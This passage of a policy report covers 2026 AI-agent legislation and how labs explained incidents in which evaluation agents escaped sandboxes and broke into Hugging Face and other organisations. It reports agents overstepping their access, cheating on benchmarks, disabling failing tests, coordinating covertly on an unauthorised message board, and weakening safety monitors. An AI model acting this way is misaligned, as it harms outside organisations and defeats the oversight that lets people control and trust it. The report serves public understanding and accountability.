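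Companies have since helped write bills elsewhere. NPR reported that Google had worked with a non-profit on Colorado's chatbot law, according to a person with knowledge of the matter, and that its lobbyist had offered the bill to a Republican legislator. The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot and requires only "technically feasible" measures against sexual content. Its critics say that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, said the exemptions were necessary for ordinary commercial uses, such as insurance or a search engine. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, said the legislators who introduced the bill had not consulted her beforehand.

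It is too early to judge enforcement because, as of early December 2026, the strongest state laws had not taken effect. New York's second law, which begins on 1 January 2027, prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including "flattery or sycophancy", and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). It doesn't define flattery, so courts may have to decide when encouragement becomes illegal. Most of Adam's Law applies from July 2027, and the first safety audits are not due until 2029. Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation that affected 2,000 children could cost an operator up to $10 million, at $5,000 per child.

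Congress has been slower than the states. The House passed its own children's online safety package on 29 June 2026, but without the duty of care that KOSA's sponsors regard as essential. Biometric Update's *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* reports that the two chambers remained divided in August. Civil liberties groups worry that such duties would lead platforms to remove lawful content or check ages more intrusively. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 have to start again, as KOSA did. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what they would do about AI.

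One critic, Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, argues that every new technology triggers a "legislative reflex" to protect children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticises many of the bills for copying measures that had already proved ineffective on social media, such as age verification and outright bans. The bills do borrow from efforts to regulate social media, and Blumenthal himself compared the two. But the newest laws also restrict behaviour specific to chatbots, such as claiming to have feelings, remembering a child's health problems or flattering the user.

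The chatbot laws barely address AI agents. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes business, research and technical assistance tools, and Colorado exempts products designed mainly for developers. A coding agent that wipes a customer's database is therefore outside both laws. Legislators wrote these exclusions to keep child-safety rules from applying to office software, so the exclusions don't show that they thought coding agents were safe or that a vendor had persuaded them its bugs were fixed.

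## How did companies explain the agent intrusions of 2026?

In July 2026, agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The coding agents that deleted data, by contrast, had been working for the people whose data they lost. Nobody could blame Hugging Face's settings for sending the agents there, so the companies running such tests had to explain the intrusions. OpenAI first described a security breach, and two months later said its models' behavior was the cause. Anthropic and Meta blamed badly configured tests. Google confirmed in September, only after press reports, that its agents had also reached outside systems.

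### The first accounts

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, accessed some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model ran them, and it had told the police. It had also fixed the flaws that let the intruder in and rebuilt the affected machines. This explained the intrusion as a fixable bug, which was reasonable because Hugging Face was responsible for fixing those flaws no matter who had used them.

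Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) instead.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, publicly available since 9 July, and the other was a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and believed it had isolated them from the internet. The models reached the internet and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the tasks.

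Sam Altman called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as quoted in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Most of OpenAI's statement also described it in security terms. The company promised stricter controls on its infrastructure and said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. It also commented on the models' behaviour, describing them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. But nearly all the changes it promised were to barriers and monitoring, so the statement belongs mainly with explanations that blame misconfigured access, even though the flaw in the barrier was previously unknown.

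A week later OpenAI added that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was true of the prototype, which the company had by then deactivated and encrypted. But the statement was more reassuring than the facts because it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public divided over whether OpenAI was apologising or advertising. The suspicion had some basis, since a company that admits its model can break into a well-defended business also shows customers how capable the model is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made roughly that point when he suggested that models were becoming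 too capable for companies to measure fully (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face 'is indicative'*). He avoided questions about the incident, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

### What the August reports added

The report came out on 26 August with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI systems, published their own review the same day. They counted about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model that should have been working alone. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Redwood Research, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

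OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded cheating much as GPT-4o's training had rewarded flattery. OpenAI found that, during one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools, and passed data to one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

The choice of test made this worse, because an agent that can't solve its task and hasn't learned to stop keeps trying other things. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

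In July, OpenAI presented the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers, which was only partly true. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and code and reasoned that the grader might also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the many agents that kept attacking Hugging Face for days could not raise their scores by doing so.

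Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join.

OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). On 5 July, after an outage, security staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They blocked the route the agents had used, told the supplier about the flaw, and let testing resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet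 through a different flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Inside OpenAI, staff treated the first compromise as a fixable bug and closed the hole they found. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the response did not understand that agents were cooperating across tests. If they had asked why the agents kept attacking the service, they would have been less confident that closing one hole was enough. AECL's engineers made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when they fixed each cause of overdose as they found it, though these agents, unlike the Therac-25's software, looked for the next flaw themselves.

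The outside review is a more trustworthy account of what the agents did than OpenAI's own report, but it is little help in judging how the company responded. OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Redwood called the exercise "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. According to METR (2026), the review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

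### "Misaligned strategies"

On 25 September OpenAI said it had first viewed the intrusion mainly as a security issue but now understood the cause as "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

OpenAI was now describing a learned tendency rather than a bug, and it did not claim to have trained that tendency away. The company has announced training intended to weaken it, for instance by rewarding a model that reports that a task is impossible and stops.

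OpenAI also pointed out that the test had run without the protections it gives customers. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, were off during the original test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

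Both explanations can be right. The second is encouraging for people who use ChatGPT, but less so for a test with hundreds of agents. As a rough calculation, a hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven. In July, only one agent had to find working credentials for Hugging Face, because it posted them where the others could pick them up.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

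On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes this admission alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic said it had misconfigured the evaluations, some of which dated back to April. By September both companies had admitted that their agents had done more than they first disclosed, according to the headline of ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

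In August, Meta confirmed the incident and blamed its testing partner, Irregular, for the misconfiguration. Bloomberg also tied Irregular to some of the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks, so one contractor's error may explain some of the failures that had looked separate.

Both companies attributed the intrusions to misconfigured access, and Meta also placed the error outside the company. These explanations are probably true, but like Irregular's own account, they don't explain why the models attacked strangers.

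A model told to attack a practice target may have no way of knowing that the machine it has reached is real, in which case the misconfiguration explains most of what happened. That explanation does not fit OpenAI's prototype, because one of its agents wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Outsiders could tell from comparable transcripts of the Anthropic and Meta tests whether those models also recognized that their targets were real.

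Google is harder to classify because it confirmed a press report. A company doing that has to say whether the incident happened, but can leave the cause for later. The public learned less from the confirmation about why Google's agents acted as they did than it would have from even a one-line bug explanation.

### How long the public waited

OpenAI has pointed out that it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion the day after linking it to its agents. Other disclosures took much longer.

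| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Earlier warning signs at OpenAI | From May | Partly in late May, again on 27 June | August |
| Agents' edits to a German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | 4 September, through Reuters |
| Agents on US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unclear | 25 September |
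| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| Intrusion during Irregular's test (Meta) | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| Outside systems (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | September, after press reports |

The wiki case is the most damaging to OpenAI's record. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August by searching the open web, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had already known about the edits for weeks.

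In a reply that Engadget printed in full in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki edits similar to misbehaviour it had already described elsewhere. It said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to write up in papers and system cards, whereas security breaches had an established procedure that included telling the victim. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that how OpenAI classified an incident determined who was told about it. As long as the company classified agents' misuse of other people's websites as research, the owners of those websites had to find out for themselves.

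OpenAI's count of affected organisations kept growing. On 28 July it mentioned four accounts on four services in connection with Hugging Face, and a few more from other tests. By 25 September it had notified "dozens" of third parties, and by 2 October more than 100, including US federal agencies (Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026)). Other reports involve an Australian government site with health information. OpenAI maintains that none of the other cases was as serious as the one at Hugging Face, but it generally doesn't name the organisations, so few outsiders can check this claim.

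Independent researchers have tied a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI said it was investigating.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six new cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can now flag an incident, and that OpenAI may publish a report before it has solved the problem. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". In October it used the framework to report the agents that had weakened its monitoring. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told NPR that the framework was a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary". OpenAI's technical staff still decide what to publish.

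### Pauses and a withheld model

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the companies also stopped some of their work, which no vendor is known to have done after the deletions at Replit or PocketOS. OpenAI immediately halted some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Besides the intrusion, OpenAI cited the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as a reason for tightening security.

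It also changed who can stop a test, and staff are now expected to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had traced an alert to real agent activity but let the run continue.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after its first overhaul failed to stop a research model from using a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. The company said it would resume only when confident of its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Expecting further pauses suggests that OpenAI did not believe it had found the bug.

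This pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them do so (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

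Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the repairs work. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

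OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model had shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessors (Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). This is the clearest contrast with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched despite its own testers' doubts and then withdrew. The two cases are not quite alike, because a vague feeling that a chatbot seems off is weaker evidence than measured deception. OpenAI also lost a product, at least for a time, which had not happened with any rollback or postmortem.

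Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. On 31 August it described these steps as efforts to improve both alignment and security. Anthropic would have had little need to pause training if the only problem had been a wrong network setting, so its actions suggest it took its models' behaviour more seriously than the phrase "misconfigured evaluations" implies.

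### More candid, or the old explanation at a larger scale?

OpenAI published far more about Hugging Face than xAI did about Grok or Amazon about Kiro. It let outsiders read the transcripts and later corrected its first account. In the same week as its July announcement, it also voluntarily disclosed that it had taken an earlier internal model offline and built new safeguards because the model had misbehaved. The blogger thezvi praised this as "one hell of a candid report" in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

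OpenAI made several of its biggest admissions after others had published first. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI promised its reporting framework the day after Reuters exposed the wiki edits. OpenAI was also reticent about some of what it disclosed. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complained that the August technical report contained almost none of the models' own reasoning, and that OpenAI thought the problem "mostly prosaic". The first complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI quoted plenty of that reasoning in the summary it published the same day. The second is stronger, because much of the plan in both documents consists of better isolation, monitoring and alerts, which any security team would recommend after a breach.

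SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* supports the misconfigured-test explanation. It argues that the intruder's speed and autonomy were new but its methods weren't, so the important advice is still to isolate whatever runs code and monitor credentials. Those precautions would have contained the damage.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It places the intrusion at the extreme end of a pattern that includes agents disabling a failing software test so that their work appears to pass. If that is right, better isolation will keep the next attack from reaching a stranger's servers, but the agents that companies sell will still have the habit behind it. The earlier case of Opus 4.6 using another person's access token supports this view, since no misconfigured test was involved.

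Calling the tests misconfigured therefore has the same weakness as Amazon's explanation of Kiro, most clearly in Meta's case. OpenAI's July statement had this weakness too, but by September the company was offering a less comfortable explanation. Anthropic's pauses were a stronger response than its statements.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has since sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that the company cannot escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI's response cites its openness in publishing a technical report, and the fact that it slowed development and held back a model.

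## What did lawmakers and regulators do after the Hugging Face intrusion?

In the eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress proposed at least six bills on AI agents or the most advanced models. Several sponsors cited the intrusion as a reason, but three of the six already existed as drafts when it became public.

Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, still listed all six as proposals on 18 November. The table omits the sixth, the CLAIM Act, which came last.

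| Bill | Main requirement | Position | Link to the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Independent vetting of companies that sell agents | Introduced 21 July | Draft released 29 June; sponsor cited the intrusion |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut down large models; incident reports | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Draft dated 13 July; sponsors cited the intrusion |
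| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; one sponsor is rewriting it | Grew out of a draft released 4 June |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for tracking and controlling agents | Proposed in September | Sponsors cited the intrusion |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability when agents hack | Announced 1 October | Followed a hearing about the intrusion |

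The Hugging Face intrusion seems to have given an existing bill, the AI AGENT Act, a new justification. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on the day of OpenAI's admission and cited Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But much of the bill is about consumer choice. It would let verified agents use the major online platforms on their owners' behalf.

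### The AI Kill Switch Act

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that the posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July. That was the last day of the intrusion, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. By then they could present it as a response to the intrusion, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claimed that it addressed the underlying problems.

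The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that meet two tests. The company's AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A hypothetical company that spent $150 million on computing but earned $50 million would be exempt, as would one that earned $2 billion from a model that cost $60 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions every year.

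A company that meets both tests would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off particular users, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
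- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by subverting a monitor or loosening its own safety restrictions. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Once DHS determined that an incident had happened, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and DHS would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime.

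A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Filing a report 30 days late could bring a penalty of up to $60 million, and ignoring a shutdown order for a week could bring up to $140 million. DHS would have to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting the amount.

### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

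The intrusion probably doesn't count as a covered incident under the bill it helped to spur, or at least OpenAI would have a strong argument that it doesn't. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a set test of hacking skill, which is structured testing on any ordinary reading. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also noted that the intrusion might not qualify.

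Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that each agent was still working on its test when it attacked. The bill leaves open whether "outside" refers to the purpose of the run or to the place where the harm occurred.

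The bill's revenue test is also ambiguous. The bill covers companies that offer "such technology" to others and earned enough from it the year before. OpenAI has attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model that it had never released. If "such technology" means each model separately, that model is exempt because nobody could buy it, and so is GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If it means a company's large models in general, OpenAI is plainly covered. The broad reading makes more sense, since the narrow one would exempt every new model in its first year, but a company facing a penalty of $20 million a day would certainly argue for the narrow one.

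It makes sense to exclude testing because researchers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, as Anthropic did in its blackmail test and Palisade did with its shutdown script. Companies might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every incident to DHS. But the exclusion as written also exempts a company whose test harms outsiders. Congress could instead exempt only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

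A report filed within 15 days of OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June might have helped, since it would have arrived by 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill excludes testing, so OpenAI would have owed no report. The bill fits OpenAI's October disclosure better, because the two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing coding work, not taking a test, and subverting a monitor is on the bill's list.

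### Standards and liability

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Josh Gottheimer, who had only written a letter about Grok in 2025, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that they were introducing it on 3 September, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) gives the date as 9 September.

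The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, a year to publish guidance on agents. The guidance would cover how organisations can keep an inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built them, record their actions in logs that cannot be altered, and revoke their access. It would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply it when buying and deploying agents. Supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet-address services that the guidance might make more valuable.

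These standards would suit a company like PocketOS better than Hugging Face. An organisation that knows which agents it runs and what their keys can do can narrow their access before something goes wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to someone else, so they would not have been on its inventory, though better monitoring might have caught them sooner.

The AI Agent Accountability Act takes a different approach by changing who pays. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally, as Dickinson Wright explains, which is hard to show when an agent breaks in without its owner's knowledge. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes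 how the bill would fill the gap:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- Developers would be liable, criminally as well as civilly, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

Under that standard, some of the explanations companies gave in 2026 would help the prosecution. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill when they escaped, so it could hardly deny having reason to know about that skill. Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured tests, which comes close to admitting that a safeguard was missing. The companies could still argue that their safeguards were reasonable and that they made an honest mistake.

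On 7 October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties are those outside the developer's contracts, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's test. But Crowell & Moring describes both liability bills as covering hacking incidents. A coding agent that wipes its own user's database with a valid key may not be hacking, so PocketOS's customers might not benefit from either bill.

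### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the bills and the least influenced by the intrusion. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they then divided the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. With four other members, they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act.

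The proposal would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviewers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. Businesses that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

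The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill explicitly extends this power to a developer's internal use of a model, so an order could cover an unreleased prototype. But "catastrophic" is a high threshold. The agents at Hugging Face took some internal datasets and several credentials, which is serious for one company but hardly a catastrophe.

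The bill's main difficulty is federal preemption. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A state that already required incident reports probably couldn't extend the requirement to tests that harm outsiders. It could do so if the bill instead set a federal floor, a minimum that states are free to exceed.

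On 19 November, Trahan shifted to treating federal law as a minimum standard. Her outline of a revised bill would keep state laws that give people more protection than the federal one and override weaker ones. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu, who once said that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress set a reasonable standard, now rejects any bill that would stop states from setting stricter rules. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

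Uniform federal rules would spare companies 50 sets of audits and reporting forms. But if those rules are weak, states could not respond to the next intrusion with stronger ones, and Congress has been slow to update technology laws.

### Investigations and a voluntary accord

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation may not have been a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September in direct response to the breach.

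Hawley also chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that companies now rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, because agents act too quickly and too often for people to supervise in detail. He asked for more public reporting of incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

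By early November, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He had also asked for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The complaint cites agents that escaped sandboxes and hijacked websites, but it also covers the company's advertising and its service to minors (Dickinson Wright).

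The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. It followed two months of incident reports and calls by several AI executives for slower development, so the intrusion was at most one of its causes. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a hearing the day after the signing, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

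Signing the accord is easy for a company, but an auditor with real access could find problems the company would rather not publish. The accord gives the government no remedy if the company dismisses that auditor.

### California and Europe

The laws that did take effect or pass in these months had earlier causes. California's SB 1119, signed in September, was a response to chatbots harming children and doesn't cover coding agents.

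The European Union could already question OpenAI under its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission demand documents and information from them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission also gained the power to fine these developers, as legislators had scheduled two years before. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, but legislators had agreed to them earlier, partly in response to Grok's sexualised images.

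### The case for restraint

Trump wrote on 14 September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN). At a G20 meeting earlier that month, his administration had urged other governments to avoid rules that could hinder profits. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Many Republicans also worry that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

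The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that development should slow down, but the companies wanted to shape how that happened. Hawley attacked executives for seeking a role in writing the rules and an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate. His suspicion is reasonable, since rules written by the largest companies might favor them over smaller competitors.

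Johnson's point is stronger than his critics allow. The drafters of the Kill Switch Act finished before they were told about the Hugging Face intrusion, and the text may not cover the intrusion. Congress might notice such a gap if it took more time. In the meantime, courts can also apply existing laws on computer crime, negligence and product liability to agents, and the suits against OpenAI will show how far those laws reach.

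Emergency powers can also go wrong. In June 2026, before the intrusion, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A bipartisan group of legislators questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The episode is an argument against improvised shutdowns, but it also supports the Kill Switch Act, which would at least set out who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how the company can appeal.

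### Did the companies' explanations weaken any bill?

No sponsor is on record as narrowing, delaying or dropping a bill because a company had fixed the fault. The Kill Switch Act excludes testing, which could benefit OpenAI, whose explanation emphasised that the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation". But the exclusion was already in the draft of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI gave that explanation, so the drafters were not responding to it.

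Under the same draft, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty shutdown switch. But a company might try to apply it to a late report or a monitor that an agent had disabled, and courts would have to decide what counts as a "technical defect". The clause suggests that legislators accept the idea of the fixable bug without any company needing to persuade them.

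The delays have ordinary explanations too. In mid-September, the House had one working week left before members went home to campaign. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, and complained of "a frustratingly slow process". The 11 AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July, mostly on subjects less contentious than safety, had not reached the floor by mid-September either.

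Further disclosures tended to strengthen the sponsors' case. On 6 August, a week after Anthropic blamed its own intrusions on misconfigured tests, Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Hawley was also unimpressed by companies that described their models as dangerous, complaining of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

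If OpenAI's explanation held off regulation anywhere, it was most likely at the White House. In June the administration had been willing to cut off Anthropic's models over what they might do, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Trump's top technology adviser was "monitoring" the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI's description of a test that went wrong may have reassured officials. But nobody in the administration gave that as a reason for the response, and the administration had just retreated from the Anthropic controls under criticism from both parties. Conversations between companies and officials are mostly private, so the public record can't rule out that the explanation influenced them.

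### After the midterms

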